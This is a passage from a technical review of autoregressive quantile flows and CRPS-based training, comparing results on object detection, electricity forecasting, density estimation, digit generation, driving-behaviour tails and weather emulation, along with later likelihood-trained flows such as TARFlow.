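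For classification, CDFR scored 0.723 on a diabetes dataset, where an ordinary neural network scored 0.717. On KC2, a dataset of software defects, CDFR scored 0.796 and the ordinary network 0.832. The paper does not name the measure, but an appendix figure suggests it is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. CDFR's gain on the first dataset is smaller than its loss on the second, so these results give no reason to prefer it for classification.

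### Bounding boxes in photographs

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. The position of a box's edge can be uncertain, for instance when something hides part of the object, and the uncertainty may be asymmetric. In one of the paper's examples, QFR's quantiles are close together around a clearly visible car but spread unevenly around a blurred, partly hidden bus.

Si and colleagues start from an existing detector that outputs a Gaussian for each box and add a separate set of layers for the quantiles. They test the result on VOC 2007, which has 9,963 images and 20 object classes. Some of the models also use variational dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

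| Model | CRPS | Calibration error | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.89 | 0.133 | 0.796 |
| QFR | 8.59 | 0.103 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian with dropout | 8.73 | – | 0.771 |
| QFR with dropout | 7.99 | – | 0.772 |

The paper measures detection accuracy by mean average precision, which here counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. QFR barely changes this accuracy, so the benefit is in the uncertainty estimates. The CRPS falls by 3% without dropout and by 8% with it. Calibration error falls by 23%, which is stronger evidence than the fall in CRPS because neither model was trained to minimize calibration error.

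However, the Gaussian detector trained for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and the quantile layers then trained for another 20. A fair control would also train the Gaussian layers for 20 more epochs. Without that control, the extra training could explain some of the improvement, especially the 3% difference in CRPS.

CDFR also beat a Gaussian baseline, with a CRPS of 6.15 against 6.85. The Gaussian baseline in the QFR test scored 8.89, although the architectures were approximately the same. The two sets of results therefore do not show whether CDFR or QFR is better for this task.

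### Electricity forecasts

The paper's largest test of a joint forecast uses hourly electricity usage records from 321 clients, which Si and colleagues divide into 70,299 series. The models forecast the next 24 hours of each series.

All three models use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series one step at a time and carries information forward. DeepAR, a standard forecasting model, outputs a Gaussian for each hour. MQ-RNN outputs five quantiles and fills in the rest by linear interpolation. The AQF passes the LSTM's output to a monotone network with one hidden layer of 20 units.

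| Model | Check score | Normalized deviation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQF | 88.02 | 9.8% | 0.723 |
| MQ-RNN | 88.91 | 9.9% | 0.712 |
| DeepAR | 89.15 | 9.9% | 0.692 |

The flow's check score is 1.3% better than DeepAR's and 1.0% better than MQ-RNN's. The second comparison is more informative because MQ-RNN also learns from quantile errors. Normalized deviation, the total absolute error divided by total usage, is nearly equal for all three models.

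The flow has the worst RMSE of the three models, 4.5% higher than DeepAR's. RMSE squares errors, so large misses get extra weight. DeepAR's Gaussian likelihood also contains a squared error, while the flow's check score grows only in proportion to the error and so penalizes rare large misses less heavily. This may explain the result, but the paper does not investigate it.

The flow and DeepAR were nearly tied when compared series by series. Their CRPS differed by less than 5% on 37.2% of the series, while the flow did better on 32.1% and DeepAR on 30.3%. The flow's lead would be hard to attribute to chance if the 70,299 series were independent, but many share a client with others and are likely to resemble them. Si and colleagues also plot two series in which DeepAR was overconfident and the flow's 80% band contained the true usage, but two chosen examples cannot establish how often this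 happens.

### Density estimation

The density estimation tests separate the effect of the loss from that of the transformer. A masked autoregressive flow (MAF), in which every component is Gaussian given the earlier ones, trains once on likelihood and once on the quantile loss. The third model, a neural autoregressive quantile flow (NAQF), uses the quantile loss and a neural transformer, with the same number of parameters. The CRPS on five UCI datasets was:

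| Dataset | MAF, likelihood | MAF, quantile loss | NAQF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSDS300 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Miniboone | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| Gas | 0.645 | 0.565 | 0.513 |
| Power | 0.542 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| Hepmass | 0.617 | 0.614 | 0.523 |

Switching to the quantile loss improves the CRPS by between 0.5% (on Hepmass) and 18% (on BSDS300). This is expected, since the CRPS measures the same thing as the quantile loss. The neural transformer improves the score by a further 1% to 15%. Both models in this second comparison train on the quantile loss, so it is the paper's clearest evidence that a more flexible shape helps.

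Researchers usually compare flows on these datasets by log-likelihood, as Durkan and colleagues did for their spline flows. Si and colleagues give no log-likelihoods for the neural flow, so readers cannot compare it with earlier models. For the MAF, Si and colleagues found little correlation between log-likelihood and the CRPS during training, and sometimes the likelihood diverged while the quantile loss improved.

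### Generated digits

The two losses conflict most in the image experiment, which uses scikit-learn's small images of handwritten digits. The three models each have five LSTM layers with 80 units. The two models with the quantile loss trained for 500 epochs and the likelihood model for 1,000.

Si and colleagues judge the samples by training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to tell generated digits from real ones. Lower accuracy means more realistic samples, and 50% is no better than guessing if the test set has equal numbers of both.

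| Model | CRPS | Log-likelihood | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAF, likelihood | 2.31 | −45 | 97.8% |
| MAF, quantile loss | 2.16 | −6,187 | 77.9% |
| NAQF | 2.14 | not reported | 72.3% |

No model was trained against this classifier, so the result is much less open to the objection that models are being graded on their own loss. The loss again accounts for most of the improvement, lowering the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points, and the neural transformer lowers it by another 6. The classifier still identifies the best samples correctly almost three quarters of the time.

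The fall in log-likelihood from −45 to −6,187 means that the model with the better samples gives the real digits a far lower probability density. Nearly constant pixels are a likely cause. Suppose a pixel at the edge of the image is almost always blank, and the model learns a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 for it. If the pixel's value in a real digit is 4 away from the Gaussian's mean, on the dataset's brightness scale of 0 to 16, the CRPS rises by about 4 but the log-likelihood falls by 3,200. Likelihood training avoids such drops by keeping the Gaussian wide, but this would add gray speckle to areas that are blank in real digits, and a classifier could easily detect it.

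The appendix repeats the comparison of losses on MNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, with a network that generates images pixel by pixel. The quantile loss lowered the CRPS from 0.279 to 0.215. The negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, rose only from −6,011 to −5,888, so the likelihood worsened much less than it had on the smaller set. Si and colleagues judge the quantile-loss samples better here too, but only by eye.

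## Later tests and uses of the method

Kuleshov's group soon used the one-dimensional version of the method to correct other models' forecasts, then extended the training loss to flows that generate many components at once. A separate team in Germany tested AQF on driving data and found a weakness in the tails.

### Quantile regression as a recalibrator

The quantile recalibration of 2018 applies one correction curve to every forecast. Kuleshov and Deshpande aim for a stronger property, distribution calibration. It requires that whenever a model issues a particular forecast $F$, the outcomes on those occasions follow $F$:

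$$P(x \le t \mid \text{forecast} = F) = F(t) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } F.$$

They illustrate the difference with a time series in which half the outcomes fall outside the model's 90% intervals. Quantile recalibration relabels the 99% interval as the 90% interval everywhere. Their method leaves narrow intervals unchanged and widens those that are already wide, so its corrected intervals are narrower overall than those from quantile recalibration.

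The correction uses one-dimensional QFR, under the name quantile function regression:

1. Train any forecasting model, holding out 15% of the training data, up to 500 points.
2. Summarize the model's forecast for each held-out point by nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9.
3. Train a small network that takes these nine numbers and a random level $\alpha$, and outputs the $\alpha$-quantile of the outcome. The loss is the check score.
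4. For a new input, compute the original forecast, take its nine quantiles and pass them through the small network.

Because the inputs in step 3 describe the forecast, the distribution that minimizes the loss is the one that calibration requires. Learning this distribution is also much easier than solving the original problem, because the network conditions on nine numbers, while the datasets have up to 159 features. Kuleshov and Deshpande prove that if the small network learns this distribution, the calibration error shrinks toward zero as the held-out data grow, and the overall score ends up no worse than the original model's.

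They tested three kinds of model on eight small regression datasets. The largest gain by far was for Bayesian linear regression on the Yacht data, where the new method lowered the check score from 2.43 to 0.35, while quantile recalibration lowered it only to 2.37. In the other 23 combinations of model and dataset, the new method lowered the check score by between zero and 18%. It did not always beat quantile recalibration. For a Bayesian neural network on the "cpu" dataset, the new method scored 31.3 and quantile recalibration scored 28.6.

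Most of the Yacht gain probably comes from more accurate central predictions rather than from calibration in the usual sense. The mean absolute error fell from 6.17 to 0.90, so the correction moved the centers of the forecasts as well as changing their widths. A linear model cannot fit a curved relationship, but a neural network that takes its predictions as input can transform them to follow the curve. The check score can't separate the effect of moving the centers from the effect of changing the widths.

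Kuleshov and Deshpande also explain why training on a proper score rarely produces calibrated forecasts by itself. A model that cannot minimize the score perfectly trades calibration against sharpness. They say this happens because models are not flexible enough and the computation involves approximations.

The argument applies to AQF too. A flow isn't restricted to a fixed shape, but the network still has to learn from limited data how the shape changes between inputs. It can also overfit, which makes the intervals too narrow for new data. QFR's calibration error on the Concrete dataset is consistent with this, at about twice what chance would produce. A user should therefore check an AQF on held-out data and could recalibrate it with the four steps above, although Kuleshov and Deshpande did not test that combination.

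They link calibration to safety because some decisions depend on a stated probability. A robot's designers can keep the chance of a crash low only if they can estimate it accurately, and a person reading an automated medical diagnosis needs to know how much to trust it.

### From quantile loss to energy score

An AQF generates one component at a time, which is slow for images. Si, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Autoregressive Energy Flows*, removed this restriction by starting from another formula for the CRPS:

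$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, x) = \mathbb{E}\,|X - x| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast $F$. The first term rewards draws close to the outcome, and the second rewards draws that differ from each other. For a uniform forecast from 10 to 20 and an outcome of 15, the terms are 2.5 and 1.67, which gives the same CRPS of 0.83 as the integral.

The energy score replaces the absolute differences with distances between vectors, optionally raised to a power between 0 and 2. It needs only samples from the model, so training requires neither a density nor a Jacobian determinant, and the network can produce all components in one pass. As a compromise, the semi-autoregressive version generates components one block at a time. With blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, an MNIST digit takes 49 steps instead of 784.

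The 2023 paper compares these models with AQF on MNIST. Its main measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better), which compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images.

| Model | FID | CRPS | Classifier accuracy | Sampling time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoregressive flow, likelihood | 100.55 | 0.279 | 100% | 195 |
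| Masked autoregressive flow, quantile loss | 85.08 | 0.215 | 98.3% | 195 |
| AQF | 61.27 | 0.228 | 98.6% | 195 |
| FFJORD (larger version), likelihood | 9.69 | 0.209 | 63.3% | 156 |
| Energy flow, one pass | 22.76 | 0.186 | 70.1% | 0.4 |
| Energy flow, 4 × 4 blocks | 7.05 | 0.187 | 56.7% | 8 |

Both the quantile loss and AQF's neural transformer improve the images as measured by FID. The quantile loss also improves CRPS and classifier accuracy, but both are slightly worse for AQF than for the simpler flow with the same loss. A classifier still identifies AQF's digits almost perfectly.

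The block model performs much better than AQF and samples about 24 times faster, but the two differ in both loss and architecture, so the energy score may not explain all of the improvement. FFJORD, a flow that transforms noise gradually by solving a differential equation, comes close to the block model's FID with likelihood training, but it takes much longer to train. The listed training times are 3,100 seconds for FFJORD and 12 seconds for the block model.

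AQF did better on smaller problems. On scikit-learn's low-resolution digits, a classifier recognized AQF's samples with 68.1% accuracy and the best energy flow's samples with 75.4%. AQF also had the lowest CRPS on three of the five UCI density datasets, but its scores there are identical to the ones Si, Bishop and Kuleshov published in 2022, so they are not independent confirmation.

The main text of the 2023 paper appears to swap two results on Miniboone. It gives the masked autoregressive flow a CRPS of 0.561 with likelihood training and 0.567 with the quantile loss, while the 2022 paper and the 2023 paper's appendix reverse these numbers. The gap is only 1%, but the swap changes which loss looks better.

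### Poor likelihoods and missing modes

Training with the energy loss produced very poor likelihoods. For Glow, an established image flow, the negative log-likelihood on MNIST rose from 2.57 with likelihood training to 7.03 with the energy loss, even though the CRPS improved slightly and the samples looked good. After inspecting generated images, Si and colleagues suggest that mode collapse is partly responsible, at least in some settings. A model with mode collapse fails to generate some kinds of data.

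Mode collapse is a familiar problem in generative adversarial networks. Energy flows have no second network to judge the samples, so Si and colleagues suspect that sample-based training in general causes the collapse. Forward training of an AQF is also sample-based.

The CRPS and the energy score penalize a model only slightly for missing a rare mode. Suppose that 1% of outcomes lie about 100 units above the rest, and a model gives them zero probability. Between the two groups, the true CDF is 0.99 and the model's is 1, so the expected CRPS rises by roughly 0.01² × 100 = 0.01. The best achievable CRPS is at least 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99, so the increase is about 1%. The energy score also squares the missing probability, so its penalty is small too. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss would be infinite.

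### A test on German highways

When a self-driving car has to brake, its predictions need to account for the plausible responses of the driver behind, including rare ones such as an unusually late reaction. Tee, De Candido and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence tested AQF on this problem in *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions* (2023). Their data come from drone recordings of six German highway sections. The models predict a following car's acceleration from its speed, the speed of the car ahead, and measures of the gap between them.

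The comparison is a useful one because the likelihood-trained flow and the AQF share an architecture. The alternatives are a Gaussian network and a separate quantile network for each level. The check scores for forward acceleration, with the nonlinear version of each flow, were:

| Quantile level | Separate networks | Gaussian | Flow, likelihood | AQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000218 | 0.000313 | 0.000319 | 0.000503 |
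| 1% | 0.001319 | 0.001382 | 0.002026 | 0.001374 |
| 50% | 0.014571 | 0.014853 | 0.014832 | 0.014524 |
| 95% | 0.003902 | 0.003977 | 0.004637 | 0.003909 |
| 99% | 0.001082 | 0.001121 | 0.001450 | 0.001286 |
| 99.9% | 0.000153 | 0.000178 | 0.000224 | 0.000612 |

AQF beats the likelihood-trained flow by 2% at the median and by 16% at the 95% level. At the 99.9% level, AQF's loss is 2.7 times the flow's, and even the Gaussian does far better than AQF. When the models also predict sideways acceleration, AQF's advantage at the median shrinks to 0.7%, and it is already 20% worse at the 99% level. The scores have no error bars, so the small differences near the median may be noise, but AQF fails in the extreme tails at both ends and in both experiments.

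Tee and colleagues suggest that random sampling is the cause. Only one uniform draw in a thousand lies above 0.999. The separate networks learn from the same recordings and do well at that level, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation.

More draws alone might not solve the problem, because extreme levels contribute so little to the loss that errors there have almost no effect on training. The check score in this test, averaged over all levels, is about 0.01. If AQF matched the separate networks at every level above 0.999, that average would fall by only about 0.005%.

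The choice of noise may also contribute. Tee and colleagues use the quantile level itself, a number between 0 and 1, as the flow's noise input. An affine function of uniform noise is also uniformly distributed, so it has no tails. This could explain why their affine AQF has a loss of 0.001259 at the 99.9% level, twice that of the nonlinear version. The nonlinear function is more flexible, but it is still bounded on the interval from 0 to 1, whereas the quantile function of a distribution with unlimited tails is not.

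### Training for the tails

These explanations suggest different remedies. If the level were converted into Gaussian noise before it entered the network, the flow would have tails from the start. Drawing extreme levels more often would increase their weight in the loss, so a model with limited capacity would use more of it to fit the tails, though the ideal solution would stay the same. Tee and colleagues mention extreme value theory, which describes the far tail with a simple formula fitted to the largest observations.

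In their study of British wind speeds, Wessel and colleagues tested two changes to the loss. The first gives extra weight to the part of the CRPS integral above a threshold of 12.5 meters per second. In the reverse training of an AQF, drawing more thresholds from that region would have the same effect. The second adds a penalty for tail miscalibration, which covers errors in both the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold and the forecast distribution of wind speeds above it.

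Both approaches improved tail calibration but worsened overall calibration. In the simplest of the three models tested, the weighted score reduced tail miscalibration by 45% but made overall calibration 14% worse. The direct penalty reduced tail miscalibration by 65%, but it nearly tripled overall miscalibration, which started low, and raised the CRPS by 4.8%. The weighted score looks like the better first choice for a user who needs the whole distribution.

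Wessel and colleagues also note that when a model cannot express the true distribution, CRPS training tends to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood. This is consistent with the calculation for missing modes, since the CRPS gives a much smaller penalty than maximum likelihood for outcomes far from the center.

### The CRPS in weather and physics models

By 2026 the CRPS had become a common training loss for models that forecast entire physical systems. This is not evidence of AQF's influence, because meteorologists were already fitting statistical forecast models with the CRPS in 2005, and the newer models work differently from AQF.

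*Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A network takes the current state of the atmosphere and some random noise, and outputs a complete future state in one pass. Repeating this with new noise gives an ensemble of possible futures, and the CRPS measures how well the ensemble matches what actually happened at each location. Diffusion models, the main alternative, need many passes for each ensemble member because they remove noise in small steps.

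Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) tested the approach's calibration in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, using simulations of four systems, including fluid flow and chemical reactions, and competing models matched in size and computing budget. Prediction intervals from CRPS-trained ensembles usually contained the truth at a rate closer to the stated one than intervals from generative models that work on compressed data. Generative models that worked on the full data were about as reliable as the ensembles, but much slower.

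However, a sum of CRPS values over locations doesn't measure whether a model captures the dependence between them. Suppose that two neighboring towns always get the same amount of rain. A model that draws the rain in each town independently gets the same total CRPS as one that gives both towns the same amount, provided that both models get each town's own distribution right. Greenbury and colleagues point out that the summed score is proper for the separate distributions but not for the joint one. Kent and Turner (2026), in *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition*, make the same point, although they call CRPS training the state of the art and use it themselves.

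AQF avoids this problem because it scores each component given the earlier ones. The model would have to forecast the second town's rain from the first town's, and independent draws would score badly. But on the 64 × 64 grids that Greenbury and colleagues use, an AQF would need 4,096 steps to generate one quantity at one time, while the ensemble models need one pass. The energy score is also sensitive to the joint distribution, and it still lets a model generate in one pass.

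Klötergens, Hanika and colleagues (2026) model the dependence between outcomes separately in *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Multivariate Time Series*. They fit a normalizing flow to each outcome on its own, then join the outcomes with a copula, which describes only how variables depend on each other and is trained by maximum likelihood. This combination outperformed models that learn everything jointly.

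Models trained with CRPS can also be unreliable over long horizons. When Park and colleagues trained models to forecast three or five days ahead in one step, the score on new data improved at first and then worsened while the training score kept improving, a sign of overfitting. They added a second training task in which the model also receives a noisy version of the future it should predict. For one architecture, this lowered the CRPS by 9% at three days but by less than 1% at 12 hours. Kent and Turner found that their ensembles could become too narrow or too wide when run beyond the training horizon or trained on noisy data.

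### The return of likelihood-trained flows

In image generation, likelihood-trained flows improved substantially after 2023. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TARFlow, a model built at Apple from the same basic parts as the masked autoregressive flow. Each layer shifts and scales one image patch at a time, using values that a Transformer computes from the earlier patches, and the next layer processes the patches in the opposite order. Stacking these layers lets the model represent much more complicated distributions than a single layer, which is restricted to Gaussian conditionals.

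TARFlow was the first model to get below 3 bits per dimension on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, a measure of likelihood for which lower is better. Its samples were comparable in quality to those of diffusion models. The poor images from likelihood training in the 2022 and 2023 experiments were therefore due at least as much to the small, simple flows as to the loss.

Noise was an important part of the recipe. Zhai and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model then generates slightly noisy images $y$, which they clean with one further step:

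$$x = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla_y \log p(y).$$

The gradient points toward images that are more probable under the model, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. This step needs the model's density, which is harder to compute with a forward-trained AQF.

To set their likelihood record, Zhai and colleagues used much weaker, uniform noise, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The training setup that gave the best likelihood therefore differed from the one that gave the best images, which supports Si and colleagues' more modest claim that likelihood is an imperfect measure of sample quality.

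In *STARFlow*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) scaled the design up to 3.8 billion parameters and generated high-resolution images from text. They kept exact maximum likelihood training and reported image quality approaching that of the best diffusion models.
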